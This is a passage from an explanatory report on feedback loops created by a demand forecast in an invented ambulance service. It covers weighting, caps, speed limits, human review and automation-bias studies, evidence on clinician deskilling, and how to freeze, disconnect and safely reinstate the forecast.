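When a warning turns out to be real, a service can keep its forecast but follow it less closely when making decisions, though it will then also react less when demand really changes. Or it can disconnect the forecast altogether, but its staff may no longer know how to work without it.

### Giving the forecast less weight

In Fernhill, the loops through the dispatchers, hospitals and volunteers have a combined k of 1.1, so the forecast climbs until it reaches some limit. Suppose all three groups stop planning for the forecast itself and plan for a blend:

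planning figure = 0.45 × forecast + 0.55 × reference figure

In this example, the reference figure is fixed at 100 calls a week. A forecast one call higher raises the planning figure by 0.45, which raises the next forecast by 1.1 × 0.45, or about 0.5. A lasting rise of one call now levels off at a rise of two calls.

Limiting the forecast's influence also slows the response to real changes. If flu pushes the forecast up by 20 calls, the planning figure rises by only nine, and the service stays underprepared until someone changes the reference figure. The hospitals' counts are a safer source for the new reference than the log, which would bring the feedback loop back. With a reference of 100, Fernhill's forecast settles at about 140. If the office makes 140 the reference a year later, the forecast rises to almost 190, which is more than the district's 150 emergencies.

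Every group has to use the blend. If the hospitals keep using the raw forecast, k is 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.7, or about 0.72, and a lasting change grows to 3.5 times its size. The planning office can prevent this by publishing only the blended figure and sending the raw forecast privately to the finance department. The published blend also reaches consumers the office doesn't know about. The office doesn't need an exact estimate of k, since a weight of 0.45 keeps the loop stable as long as the true k is below 2.2.

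### Caps, speed limits and graded responses

A cap limits how far the forecast can move a decision, and a speed limit restricts how fast it can do so. The table shows Fernhill's forecast after the volunteers join, starting from 100 and assuming the service has enough vehicles to send.

| Rule for the planning figure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals the forecast | 120 | 142 | 150 | Stays at 150, the number of emergencies |
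| Weight of 0.45, reference of 100 | 120 | 130 | 135 | Settles at about 140 |
| Never above 110 | 120 | 131 | 131 | Stays at 131 |
| Rises by at most five a week | 120 | 125.5 | 131 | Reaches 150 in week 7 |

The extra vehicle hours in Fernhill come from other districts, whose callers may need them more. The climb can still look like success, because crews are reaching more people in Fernhill.

The cap limits the damage but doesn't weaken the loop below it. It also applies during a heatwave or a major accident, when decisions most need to change, so someone on every shift needs the authority to lift it. The speed limit doesn't stop the climb either, but it gives the office four more weeks to notice. It also helps with growing swings. With k at −1.2, a limit of five calls a week keeps the planning figure from swinging by more than five, but a real rise of 30 calls then takes six weeks to be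 fully reflected in the plans.

Eastgate and Millbrook need a different remedy because their problem comes from giving the whole vehicle to whichever district has the higher forecast. Dispatchers could instead divide the vehicle's week in proportion to the two forecasts. With forecasts of 96 for Eastgate and 88 for Millbrook, Eastgate would get 52% of the hours. If logged calls rise linearly with those hours, the next counts would be 92.2 and 91.8, nearly closing the gap of eight calls. Crews would still reach 184 people in total, or slightly fewer if the vehicle loses time driving between the districts. Some decisions, such as whether a patient gets a ventilator, can't be divided this way.

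### Staggering, separate models and spare capacity

Four hospitals that use the same forecast to set their shifts could each review those shifts in a different week of the month. A one-week error would then affect only one hospital, and the other three could take some of its patients. However, the last hospital to review its shifts would react to a real change three weeks late, and an error that lasted a month would still affect all four.

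The hospitals could also forecast from their own arrival counts. This would remove their 0.4 from Fernhill's loop and lower k from 1.1 to 0.7, but they would have to maintain another model, perhaps a less accurate one. Buying a model from another supplier would help much less if it were trained on the same ambulance log, because it would learn the same undercount, and models from different suppliers often share errors.

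Some evidence suggests that a second opinion from other models helps people catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group received both aids together, the trial can't show how much the variety of models contributed.

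Whatever limits the service chooses, it needs some records that the forecast didn't influence, both to train the next model and to set the reference figure. It can collect these in districts or weeks with a fixed rota, but the patients affected lose any benefit the forecast brings.

Spare capacity is the simplest remedy and often the most expensive. With a second spare vehicle, Eastgate and Millbrook could each have one all the time. Both would log 96 calls, crews would reach 416 more people a year, and the forecast would no longer affect where the spare vehicles are placed. The service would have to pay another crew, who would sometimes be idle.

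### Does a human reviewer break the loop?

A model can cause a runaway effect even when a person makes the final decision, though organisations often say it can't, because people usually move part of the way towards the model's advice. The person rules out the effect only if they would decide the same way whatever the model predicted.

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* measured how far clinicians move their estimates towards advice. They estimated the chance that a patient with advanced cancer would soon die, saw some advice, and could then revise their estimate. On average they moved 44% of the way towards advice from an algorithm and 31% of the way towards advice from another clinician. If Fernhill's planners responded to the forecast as the clinicians did to the algorithm, k would be 1.1 × 0.44, or about 0.48, so review would weaken the loop about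 as much as the deliberate weight of 0.45. But this requires a first estimate that is independent of the forecast. If a dispatcher learned from last year's forecasts that Eastgate is busier, her first estimate already reflects them, and her review would weaken the loop less.

How much a model's advice influences people varies greatly between settings. In Copenhagen, a program listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it suspected a cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomly showed or suppressed the alerts. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% of 336 when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain. They had some reason to be sceptical, since about 82% of all the alerts were false. Following every alert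 would have caught 54 more arrests and increased emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. Human review largely kept the predictions from changing decisions in this case, but most of the possible benefit was lost as a result.

In another experiment, radiologists deferred far too much to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and those for 12 of the 40 test cases were wrong, far more than a real system would produce. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect in radiography, where incorrect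 feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

Training doesn't reliably stop people from deferring to a model. All 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice was wrong in half the cases scored 73.3%. The study had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

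The most encouraging result comes from a simulated intensive care ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) asked 38 physicians whether they would stop a recommended drug dose from going to the patient automatically. They stopped 83% of unsafe doses, or 92% including those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of safe doses. The physicians were under no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme.

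There is less evidence from control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid control rooms as at an early stage. It cites GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, which gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded grid and lets them choose. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four kinds of support, one of them with AI, in a simulated chemical plant, but its 92 participants were mostly engineering students, who can't represent operators with habits formed over years.

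The experiments with wrong advice all test whether people can spot it. Wrong advice is harder to spot in a feedback loop, because the forecasts match the log. To do better than the model, a dispatcher needs information that the loop hasn't affected, such as the hospitals' counts, and she should write down her own choice before she sees the forecast.

### Do people lose the skill?

A reviewer also has to remain able to do the work unaided. The best-known evidence that this ability can decline is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced and the three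 months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before they had it. A change in patients would explain both declines more easily than lost skill would. But the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas.

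van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, suggested that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this safe if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or misleading. In reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial then tested a planned withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the clinics removed it. These are the shares of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

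| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly after removal. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after removal, so the result for that group is weak.

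Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study, even found better later results among trainees who had learned with AI. Lasting loss of skill therefore looks possible but unproven, and a service can check for it cheaply by regularly measuring how well staff work without AI.

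The Polish result, if it holds up, also makes hold-out data less reliable. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group were performing below their old standard. In the ambulance service, a fixed-rota district is a fair comparison only if its dispatchers don't rely on the forecast elsewhere.

### Why switching off is a shock

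Suppose Fernhill's forecast has settled at 140 under the blend, and then the page goes blank. Dispatchers, hospitals and volunteers all fall back on the reference figure of 100 on the same day. Next week's log, by the earlier formula, is 10 + 1.1 × 100 = 120. Crews fail to reach 20 people they would have reached the week before, although the number of emergencies hasn't changed. If some groups have no fallback, as with the volunteers in the inventory, more people could go without help.

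Freezing the forecast is less disruptive. The office stops updating the forecast but leaves the last figure on the page, clearly dated. This stops the loop at once, because new log entries no longer change the figure, and the vehicles and shifts stay where they were. The office can then move the figure towards the hospitals' counts over several weeks. Freezing also preserves any existing unfairness, so it would be a poor permanent arrangement for Millbrook. If bad data caused the problem, the office has to go back to the last figure from before the fault.

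When a hospital disconnects a model that produces alerts, it can't keep using the last risk scores, because yesterday's score is a poor guide to a patient's condition today. Staff have to do extra work instead, such as more frequent checks of vital signs, and the hospital needs enough staff to do it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) recommends that a system make no prediction when its confidence or its input data is insufficient. The screen then has to show that no prediction was made, since staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that failed to mark them.

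The Copenhagen service shows how easy disconnection can be when nobody depends on the model. Because of downtime, the program processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 emergency calls received during the 16-month trial, and dispatchers handled the other quarter without it. Alerts had made little difference to how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognised, so losing them probably did little harm. Removal was more harmful for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, whose detection rate fell from 39.5% to 36.3%. Withdrawing a useful tool takes away its benefit even if nobody has lost any skill.

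### Rehearsing, ordering and reversing a disconnection

A written fallback plan is easy to overestimate because staff who have worked without the model leave. If a quarter of dispatchers leave at random each year and are replaced, 44% of the staff will never have worked without the forecast two years after it is introduced. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without it.

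The invented service could first rehearse disconnecting the model at one desk on a quiet morning, with a supervisor who can still see the forecast and step in. Later rehearsals could cover a busy evening, then a whole week that includes the hospitals. After each one, the service would compare how many people no crew reached and how long each decision took. It would also note who phoned to ask where the figures had gone, since the callers may include consumers of the forecast missing from the inventory. Because rehearsals can make the service worse for real patients, the first ones should be short.

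The person leading the shift should be able to freeze the forecast without asking anyone. A planning office that works 40 hours a week is closed 76% of the time, and a supplier's helpline staff may not understand what the dispatchers are doing. This makes unnecessary freezes more likely, but a freeze is mild and the planning office can reverse it. Turning the forecast back on can wait until the heads of planning and dispatch agree. Whoever orders the freeze must also tell the hospitals and neighbouring services, because they can't see the dispatch desk.

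The forecast should first return in silent mode and be checked against the hospitals' counts. The service could then raise the forecast's weight to 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, which gives a k of about 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5. When k is 0.5, an error takes four weeks to fall below a tenth of its original size, and the hospitals need two weeks to change their shifts, so each stage should last at least six weeks. The whole return takes more than four months, during which patients get only part of the forecast's benefit. The office should label the records from the disconnection because they are among the few that the forecast hasn't influenced.

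### Matching the response to the warning

Disconnecting the model would be the wrong response to many warnings. The limits in the table are invented, and a service would set its own before it needed them.

| Warning | First action | Before returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are missing or late | Use the last good forecast, or start manual checks if the model produces alerts | The data feed works for a full week |
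| Patients do better than predicted | Keep the model and find out whether treatment explains the gap | No restriction to lift |
| Patients do worse than predicted | Stop using the prediction to withhold or delay care, and have senior staff review recent cases | The service knows the cause, and has not simply retrained the model |
| A test with random changes puts k above 0.7 | Lower the forecast's weight in every decision | A new test puts k below 0.5 |
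| The forecast swings further each week | Limit the speed of change | Swings shrink for four weeks |
| Queues or borrowed crews increase next door | Cap the forecast's effect and return the crews | The neighbouring service confirms that its waits have recovered |
| Several hospitals run short on the same nights | Add standby staff, then stagger the reviews of shifts | Shortages no longer coincide |
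| Staff hardly ever depart from the forecast | Ask for their choice before showing it, and schedule shifts without it | Unaided work meets the agreed standard |
| An unknown consumer appears | Leave its access in place while finding out what it decides | The use has an owner and a fallback |

A reviewer judging whether a service has its model under control should ask for the record behind these actions. It should contain every forecast as published, the weight, cap and speed limit in force on that date, and the decisions that followed. Abdelqader and colleagues recommend audit trails for risk alerts, and want hospitals to monitor overrides and how long staff take to act. They also advise deciding, before buying the tool, who is accountable for a failure. Sánchez adds that a written reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation would make disagreements visible. The reviewer also needs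 the choices staff wrote down before seeing each forecast, because a record of overrides alone would miss cases where staff agreed with a bad forecast.

The same record should list each alarm, what the service did in response, including any decision to do nothing, and the date and result of every rehearsal. A reviewer can test the record by picking one alarm from last winter and asking the people on that shift who saw it, what they changed, and how many patients the hospitals counted in the following weeks.
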